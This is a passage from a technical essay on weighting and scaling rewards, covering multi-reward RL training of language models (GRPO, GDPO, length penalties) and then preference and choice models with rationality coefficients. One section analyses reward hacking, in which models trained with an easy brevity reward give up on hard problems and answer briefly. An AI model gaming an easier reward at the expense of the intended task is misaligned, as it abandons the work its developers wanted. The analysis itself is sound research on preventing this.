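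Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, published in January, normalise each reward separately before adding. Their method works as follows:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the chosen weights and add them up.
3. Normalise these sums over the whole training batch, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

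The main motivation for GDPO is that GRPO loses information. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both, before batch normalisation.

GDPO also removes the effect of units. As *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its value after group standardisation. A developer who switches a reward from a 0–1 scale to a 0–10 scale should therefore keep the same weight. Dividing the weight by 10, which is the right correction in an ordinary linear reward, would cut the reward's influence to a tenth.

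Differences in scale can cause problems in training. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models with one reward for agreement between answers, which lies between 0 and 1, and another for the model's confidence, whose size depends on the vocabulary. When they combined the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the gradient by about a factor of ten and accuracy fell. They solved this by normalising each reward separately. Scale wasn't the only problem, because training still deteriorated after about 240 steps until they added a further penalty.

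Scale may also have affected the results of Liu and colleagues' experiment on calling software tools, because the format reward was 0 or 1 and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. They didn't test rescaling the correctness reward on its own, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from scale.

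With GDPO, the same weights give a different trade-off between the original rewards from question to question. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and 1 is too long. The standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for length. With equal weights and before the batch normalisation, being wrong lowers an answer's advantage by 2.0, and being too long lowers it by 4.1. If half of the answers were too long, both reductions would be 2.0, so the method penalises a failure more when it is rare.

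### Easy objectives and low weights

Liu and colleagues also tested whether length has less effect on a model's behaviour when its weight is lower. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on maths problems. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). Both rewards were 0 or 1, so they had the same scale. The researchers kept the weight on correctness at 1 and varied the weight on length.

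The middle columns of the table show the percentage of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition. That percentage was 85.6% before this training. For the last two columns, Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was correct.

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, only if correct | GDPO, only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
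| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the original length reward, halving the weight made almost no difference, and even with a weight of 0.25, over 95% of the answers were short enough. Liu and colleagues conclude that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. In a similar run with a smaller model, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first.

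I̶n̶ part, though, the models may simply have been doing what the rewards asked for.

A long answer gives up the length reward, so it increases the expected reward only if the extra length raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the weight. At a weight of 0.25, that is more than 25 percentage points. GRPO with equal weights removed nearly all long answers, and accuracy on AIME fell from 55.4% to 50.2%, which suggests that the extra length raised accuracy by far less than 25 points on average. None of the four weights was low compared with that gain. Testing weights such as 0.02 would help show whether changing the weights changes the model's behaviour.

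The harder a task is, the lower the weight on an easier, competing reward has to be to keep the model from giving up on the task. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) analyses a model that can aim either for an easy reward, which it always gets, or for a hard one, which it gets with probability ρ. In the simplest case, no answer earns both. If the hard reward has a weight of 1 and the easy one a weight of w, the easy option has the higher expected reward whenever w is greater than ρ. For a question that the model solves 5% of the time, even a weight of 0.1 on brevity gives the model a higher expected reward for giving up and answering briefly than for trying to solve it.

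Li and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, an idealised version of GRPO always ends up choosing the easy option, even if it starts out preferring the hard one. In their experiments, lowering the weight on the easy reward delayed this collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. This fits the calculation above, since ρ differs between questions and between models. Normalising each reward separately didn't prevent the collapse either, so the cause isn't a difference in scale. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat scale and difficulty as separate problems when training a medical model. They first normalise the rewards and then adjust the weights for difficulty, among other things.

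Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one works better than lowering the easy reward's weight. When Li and colleagues used a version of this instead of adding the rewards, the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of four attempts rose from 22% to 58%. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GDPO with equal weights and the conditional reward reached 57.7% on AIME, against 53.1% with the original length reward. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, each answered 16 times, so small differences between these percentages could be noise.

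The conditional reward also made the weight on length more effective. Under GRPO, the percentage of overlong answers rose with each reduction in the weight, but under GDPO it jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then barely changed.

The condition changes the reward function itself, because the length reward now depends on correctness. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time with a long answer and 10% of the time with a short one. With the original reward and a weight of 0.25 on length, a short answer earns 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 on average and a long one earns 0.30. With the conditional reward, a short answer earns 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.125 at the same weight and 0.20 at a weight of 1, so the long answer earns more in both cases. On this problem, a weight of 0.25 in the original reward therefore favours short answers more than a weight of 1 in the conditional one, although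 both length rewards are either 0 or 1.

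## Comparing weights between people, datasets and kinds of feedback

Two people's weights on the same feature have the same unit, while weights on different features may not. However, choices determine only the product of β and the weights, so a gap between two people's fitted weights may come from how consistently they choose.

Suppose three managers, Ana, Ben and Carla, answer questions about the delivery robot's routes. A researcher fits a noisy-choice model to each person's answers and leaves out β.

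| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on path length and time near people | −0.02, −0.5 | −0.02, −0.5 | −0.02, −0.2 |
| β | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Fitted weights | −0.02, −0.5 | −0.2, −5 | −0.2, −2 |
| Distance that offsets 1 s near a person | 25 m | 25 m | 10 m |
| Chooses route B over route A | 55% | 88% | 2% |
| Chooses the shorter of two routes that differ only by 10 m | 55% | 88% | 88% |

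Ben's fitted weights are ten times Ana's, but only β differs between them, as with the manager who tired during a long shift, so the larger weights don't show that Ben cares more about safety. Comparing Ana's fitted weights with Carla's is even more misleading. Carla's weight on time near people is four times Ana's, yet she would accept only 10 m of extra path to avoid a second near a person, while Ana would accept 25 m.

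The fitted weights are still the right ones for predicting each manager's choices, but trade-off ratios are safer for comparing what the managers want, because β cancels out.

### Features normalised separately

Normalising the features separately for each group can distort the trade-offs too. Suppose Ana runs the warehouse and Ben runs the clinic, and the researcher divides each feature by its range in the warehouse for Ana and by its range in the clinic for Ben.

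| | Ana, warehouse | Ben, clinic | Ben's weight divided by Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | −4 | −10 | 2.5 |
| Time near people | −2 | −50 | 25 |

No single factor now turns Ana's weights into Ben's. Scaling both vectors to unit length removes the effect of β but gives weights of −0.89 and −0.45 for Ana and −0.20 and −0.98 for Ben, so Ana seems to care mostly about path length and Ben mostly about people. If the researcher uses the same ranges for both managers, say 200 m and 10 s, Ben's weights are again exactly ten times Ana's.

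Scores of "relative importance" also cancel out β. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention*, a survey in South Africa and Zimbabwe, takes the gap between the highest and lowest weight within each attribute and rescales these gaps so that the most important attribute scores 10. Multiplying all of a group's weights by ten therefore leaves its scores unchanged. However, each score is relative to the group's own top attribute, so if a group came to care more about that attribute and nothing else changed, its scores for all the others would fall.

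### The Swait–Louviere test

Swait and Louviere (1993) proposed a way to compare logit models fitted to two datasets. It requires the same features in the same units, and works as follows:

1. Fit each dataset separately and add up the two log-likelihoods (a log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed choices).
2. Fit both datasets together with one set of weights and a relative scale factor μ, which multiplies all the weights for the second dataset. The first dataset's scale is fixed at 1, which is also how *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?* compares its datasets.
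3. Test whether the weights agree up to the factor μ. With K weights, the separate fits have 2K free numbers and the joint fit has K + 1. If the weights do agree, twice the drop in log-likelihood roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.
4. If step 3 doesn't reject agreement, fit both datasets again with μ = 1, and compare twice the further drop with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

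Suppose Ana and Ben each answer both questions in the first table 100 times. On each question, Ana picks the better route 55 times and Ben picks it 88 times.

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Separate weights | −211.0 |
| Same weights up to a factor (μ = 9.9) | −211.0 |
| Same weights, μ = 1 | −239.0 |

The first test statistic is 0 and the second is 56, and the 5% threshold for both is 3.84. The researcher can therefore treat Ana's and Ben's trade-offs as equal, but not the lengths of their weight vectors. The test can't show why the lengths differ. Ben may be more careful, or both features may matter more to him.

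A rejection at step 3 means that no single factor turns one group's weights into the other's. If the model is right for both groups, at least one trade-off differs between them, though the test doesn't show which. A rejection can also result from normalising the groups separately, from a missing feature that matters in only one group, or from a β that varies between questions.

After such a rejection, step 4 no longer makes sense, because there is no common factor to test. In the HIV study, the test rejected equal preferences with a statistic of 44.47, and the researchers modelled the countries separately.

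### Differences that the test misses

Failing to reject agreement is weak evidence of agreement, especially if one group's choices are noisy. Suppose a researcher compares Ana with Carla, who picks route B 2 times out of 100 and the shorter route 88 times out of 100. The joint model fits Carla's answers exactly and gives Ana a scale factor close to zero, which treats her choices as random. Since they are nearly random, this lowers the log-likelihood by only 1.0. The test statistic is 2.0, so the test does not reject the hypothesis that the two have the same preferences up to scale, although one would accept 25 m and the other 10 m. With four times as many answers in the same proportions, the statistic would be 8.0 and the test would reject the hypothesis.

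Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, found the same problem in a survey of 318 people about ways to compensate for damage to marine wildlife. They compared 68 people who seemed to have answered at random with the other 250. They could reject the hypothesis that the two groups had equal weights, but not the hypothesis that the weights were equal up to a scale factor (p = 0.08). The estimated factor was about 0.00000002, which made the supposedly shared weights practically zero for the 68. A researcher would probably notice such an extreme value.

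In their simulated example, the difference in preferences is harder to spot. There were two groups of 5,000 people. Group A's true weights on four attributes were 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2. Group B's were 0, 0, 1 and −1, and its choices were noisier. A test of whether the two sets of weights were equal up to a scale factor did not reject equality (the statistic was 0.02, against a threshold of 7.81), and the estimated factor was 0.32. The results therefore looked like one set of preferences with different amounts of noise, even though group B ignored two of the attributes.

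The reason is a lack of statistical power. Group A's fitted weight on the first attribute was 0.12, so exact proportionality would give group B a weight of about 0.04 instead of 0. The reported significance levels suggest a standard error of around 0.05. Davis and colleagues note that the weights on the first two attributes stop being significant once the model is expressed on group B's scale. That loss of significance is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show that the weights are zero. With real data, the researcher couldn't tell whether group B ignored the attributes or cared about them a little.

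Davis and colleagues recommend reporting each group's scale factor and rescaled weights, because the factor is an estimate. In another of their simulations, a weight of −0.65 was 5.2 standard errors from zero for the more consistent class of people. When rescaled for the less consistent class, it was −0.14 and only 1.8 standard errors from zero, because the uncertainty in the factor carried over to the weight.

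### Assuming that one weight is the same

To find out how individual weights differ once the groups' scales are equal, a researcher has to make an assumption about at least one weight. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, which compared Scotland and Sweden, assumed that people in both countries had the same preferences about the purpose of the research, and used this attribute to estimate the relative scale.

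The conclusion can depend on which attribute the researcher assumes two people care about equally. Ben's fitted weights are −0.2 for path length and −5 for time near people, and Carla's are −0.2 and −2. If they care equally about path length, their weights have the same scale and Carla minds being near people 60% less than Ben does. If they care equally about time near people, Carla's scale is 0.4 times Ben's, and after correcting for this she minds path length 2.5 times as much as he does. Both descriptions give the same choice probabilities and the same trade-offs, 25 m for Ben and 10 m for Carla.

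The Scottish and Swedish study chose its attribute because the weights on it didn't differ significantly in a model that assumed equal scales. Choosing an attribute this way tends to produce a relative scale close to 1. If one country's β were twice the other's, equal fitted weights on an attribute would mean that people in the two countries valued it differently. It would be better to choose an attribute for a reason from outside the choice data, for instance because it is a price that both groups pay in the same currency.

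### Noise or taste

The problem gets harder when researchers try to separate noise from taste for each person in a population. They usually start from a mixed logit model, in which each person has their own weights, and estimate how these weights are distributed. In many applications, they assume a normal distribution.

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a paper published in final form in 2010, argued that much of the variation between people is in scale. In their simplest model, everyone has the same trade-offs, and each person n multiplies a common weight vector by a positive number σₙ. Their generalised model combines σₙ with individual differences in the weights. In its simpler form, person n's weight on feature i is

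wₙᵢ = σₙ (w̄ᵢ + dₙᵢ),

where w̄ᵢ is the average weight and dₙᵢ is the person's deviation from it.

They compared these models with an ordinary mixed logit on ten datasets, which covered choices about medical procedures, mobile phones, food delivery, holidays and charge cards. On two criteria that penalise extra parameters, a model with σₙ scored best in all ten datasets. This was the generalised model in seven and the simplest model in three. On a third criterion, with a smaller penalty, the ordinary mixed logit scored slightly better for the two charge card datasets. Scale alone accounted for a larger share of the improvement in fit for medical and phone choices than for the others, perhaps because medical procedures and phones are harder to evaluate.

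Hess and Rose argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (2012) that this better fit is not definite evidence about noise. The data determine only the distribution of the product σₙ(w̄ᵢ + dₙᵢ), and an ordinary mixed logit whose weights can be correlated already allows for differences in scale. Multiplying normally distributed weights by a random σₙ also gives a more flexible distribution, which may fit better for reasons unrelated to consistency.

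They illustrated this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, each between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The models in the table let the weights on time and cost be correlated.

| Assumed distribution of the weights | Log-likelihood without σₙ | Log-likelihood with σₙ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −9,654 | −9,347 |
| Lognormal | −9,327 | −9,324 |

Adding σₙ improves the fit enormously when the weights are normal, but very little when they are lognormal. Hess and Rose also gave σₙ a lognormal distribution, and the product of two lognormal variables is lognormal, so σₙ adds nothing that lognormal weights couldn't already express. They attribute the remaining difference to simulation error. A researcher who tried only normal weights might therefore mistake the improvement for proof that some people choose more consistently than others.

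The treatment of scale also affected the estimated trade-off. With identical weights for everyone, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was 37.91 Danish kroner. Allowing people to differ in scale, but not in their trade-offs, lowered this to 8.65 kroner. Treating all variation between people as a difference in scale can therefore distort even the ratios between weights.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain why researchers can't identify the cause of a correlation between weights from the correlation alone. Some people who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also respond strongly to cheap loans, which makes the correlation between the two weights more positive. Other people dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates, which makes it more negative. Differences in scale also make it more positive. A researcher who estimates a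 correlation of 0.3 can't tell how much each cause contributed.

With 12 features, a full model has 66 correlations. The usual version of the generalised model represents them all with a single parameter, which can reflect correlation from any source, not just noise. Hess and Train accept only a much weaker conclusion, that a researcher who compares the restricted model with the full one may fail to reject the hypothesis that the correlations have the pattern that differences in scale would produce.

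The critics are right that the data cannot distinguish variation in noise from variation in the length of the weight vector, as Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are still useful for predicting choices, because they show that independent normal weights often describe populations badly. If half of all managers were like Ana and half like Ben, everyone would have a trade-off of 25 m. A model that treated the two weights as independent would also predict managers who combine −0.2 with −0.5, a trade-off of 2.5 m, and managers who combine −0.02 with −5, a trade-off of 250 m. Each of these two groups would make up a quarter of the predicted population.

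Hess and Rose explicitly exempt studies that link scale to something measured, such as group membership in Swait and Louviere's test. They also suggest collecting extra data on the quality of people's answers, which can support the claim that a group is noisier. Proportional weights alone are not enough to support that claim.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

The same people can also be more consistent in one kind of answer than in another. Davis and colleagues analysed a survey in which 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations saw four reasons at a time for not monitoring their fishing grounds, and picked the most and the least important. The test didn't reject the hypothesis that both kinds of choice had the same weights, apart from a scale factor of 0.37 for the "least important" answers. But the agreement was rough. One reason had a weight of 0.69 in the "most important"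 choices and −0.16 in the "least important" ones, and with so few people the test could easily have missed a real difference.

A robot that learns from several kinds of feedback has to deal with this too. Jeon and colleagues propose giving each piece of feedback its own rationality coefficient. If the person's i-th choice is the trajectory ξᵢ from a set of options Cᵢ, the likelihood for a linear reward is

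∏ᵢ exp(βᵢ w·φ(ξᵢ)) / Σ exp(βᵢ w·φ(ξ)),

where each sum runs over the trajectories ξ in Cᵢ. The formula also covers corrections, in which someone pushes a robot arm off its planned path. The options are then all the pushes the person could have made. The model translates each push into a trajectory by smoothly bending the planned path to pass through the new position.

The overall scale of the βᵢ is again arbitrary. But if each kind of feedback has a single coefficient, the data can determine the ratios between these coefficients, because all kinds share the same weights. A researcher can set β to 1 for comparisons and estimate the others relative to that, as in step 2 of Swait and Louviere's procedure, then test whether all kinds of feedback imply the same trade-offs.

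Getting these ratios wrong can reverse what the robot learns. Suppose a manager has the usual weights, answers comparisons with a β of 10 and steers the robot by remote control with a β of 1. The manager picks route B over A in two comparisons, but takes route A in 7 of 10 demonstrations. That would happen by chance about 10% of the time. The robot compares the true weights with an alternative pair, −0.02 per metre and −0.3 per second, under which A is better by 0.2.

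| β for comparisons | β for demonstrations | Which weights the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (correct) | true weights, 25 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 | rival weights, 55 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | rival weights, 1.5 to 1 |

No single β can give the right answer here, because the demonstrations outweigh the comparisons whenever both are treated equally. Such differences are plausible in practice, since Ghosal and colleagues' participants were also much more consistent in comparisons than in demonstrations.

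The fitted coefficients depend partly on which options the researcher assumes people chose from, so they don't directly measure how carefully people give each kind of feedback. Suppose someone chooses the best route 90% of the time, and every alternative has a reward lower by 1. With one alternative, β is 2.2. If the researcher assumes nine alternatives, β is 4.4. The options in a comparison are explicit, but for demonstrations and corrections the researcher has to guess which ones the person considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that this guess may be wrong.

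Their formula also assumes the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known. But people may choose the kind of feedback to suit the situation. Someone who switches the robot off has also decided against correcting it, which suggests a small correction wouldn't have been enough. Jeon and colleagues propose modelling the choice of feedback as another noisy choice, with its own rationality coefficient.

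### Clustering by reward and temperature

Sometimes a researcher has a collection of trajectories but doesn't know which of them reflect the same preferences. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, sort such trajectories by reward and by temperature, the inverse of β. Their model has K rewards and H temperatures, and every trajectory comes from one of the K × H combinations. The fit goes roughly as follows:

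1. Start with a guess for the rewards, the temperatures and the share of trajectories in each combination.
2. For each trajectory, calculate the probability that it came from each combination.
3. Use these probabilities to update the shares, the rewards and the temperatures, and scale each reward's weight vector back to length 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

They do this for several values of K and H and pick the best by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters.

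Zhu and colleagues prove that the distribution of sufficiently long trajectories determines K, H, the rewards, the temperatures and the shares, apart from the order in which they are listed. The theorem has these conditions:

- The researcher knows the environment's transition probabilities, the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and the features.
- Every state is reachable from every other state.
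- The features average to zero over the actions in each state, which rules out potential shaping. They are also uncorrelated and have equal variance under a fixed weighting of states and actions.
- All reward vectors have length 1, with the same normalised features for every group.
- Each trajectory has at least 2KH|S| − 1 steps, where |S| is the number of states. This length is sufficient but may not be necessary.

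The proof works because a long enough trajectory shows how often someone takes each action in each state. These frequencies determine the policy, and under the conditions above only one pair of reward and temperature produces that policy.

The theorem doesn't contradict Hess and Rose, because the unit-length condition supplies the missing information. Under that condition, two people with proportional rewards by definition have the same reward and different temperatures.

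Comparing temperatures between people with different rewards also depends on the normalisation. With path length in metres, scaling the weights to unit length gives Ben a β of 5.0 and Carla one of 2.0. With path length in kilometres, both have a β of 200. We would therefore need two temperatures to model these managers in metres but only one in kilometres. By contrast, Ben is ten times as consistent as Ana in either unit, because their trade-offs are the same.

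Zhu and colleagues also prove that a model with K × H rewards and a single temperature can't reproduce a model with several temperatures, provided that the trajectories are long enough and no combination is empty or duplicated. The proof again relies on the rewards having unit length. If they could have any length, dividing each one by its temperature would reproduce every combination exactly. Hess and Train similarly point out that an ordinary model with enough freely estimated classes is more flexible than one that sorts people into classes by both taste and scale. However, the crossed model needs fewer parameters. With five features, four rewards and three temperatures, it has 30, compared with 71 for twelve unrestricted rewards.

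In simulations on an 80-cell grid with 300 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, the criterion selected the correct K and H in 90% to 100% of runs. The crossed model also predicted new trajectories better than a single-temperature model with the same number of groups, but by at most about 0.002 in log-likelihood per step. With trajectories of only 10 steps, more data improved the estimated rewards but hardly improved the sorting of individual trajectories into groups.

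Zhu and colleagues then applied the method to the autumn migration of white storks, using 140 tracks from 79 birds. The best model had four rewards and three temperatures (0.54, 0.80 and 1.05). Evidence for more than one temperature was strong, since the best single-temperature model had a BIC 179 points higher (lower is better). The number of rewards is less certain, because a model with three rewards and three temperatures scored only 1.75 points worse. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a group that migrated southwest, and older birds to one that stayed in the north.

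The theorem's guarantee does not apply to these data. The map has 7,893 cells, so the sufficient length is about 189,000 daily steps, but each track covers at most 92 days. The temperatures are also unevenly distributed across the groups. All six tracks assigned to one of the southern migration groups have the highest temperature, so temperatures cannot be compared within that group. The label "high" also depends on how the researchers normalised the rewards.

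Within a group, the temperatures are easier to interpret. Among the birds that stayed in the north, the measure of how closely movements followed one direction fell from 0.86 to 0.52 and then 0.32 as the temperature rose. Across the groups, birds with higher temperatures tended to be further ahead on the migration route. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the birds in front move less regularly because they are searching for rising air, which the birds behind can then use. The model's reward function has features for location and staying put, but none for rising air or other birds. If they are right, a high temperature partly reflects a purpose that the model leaves out.
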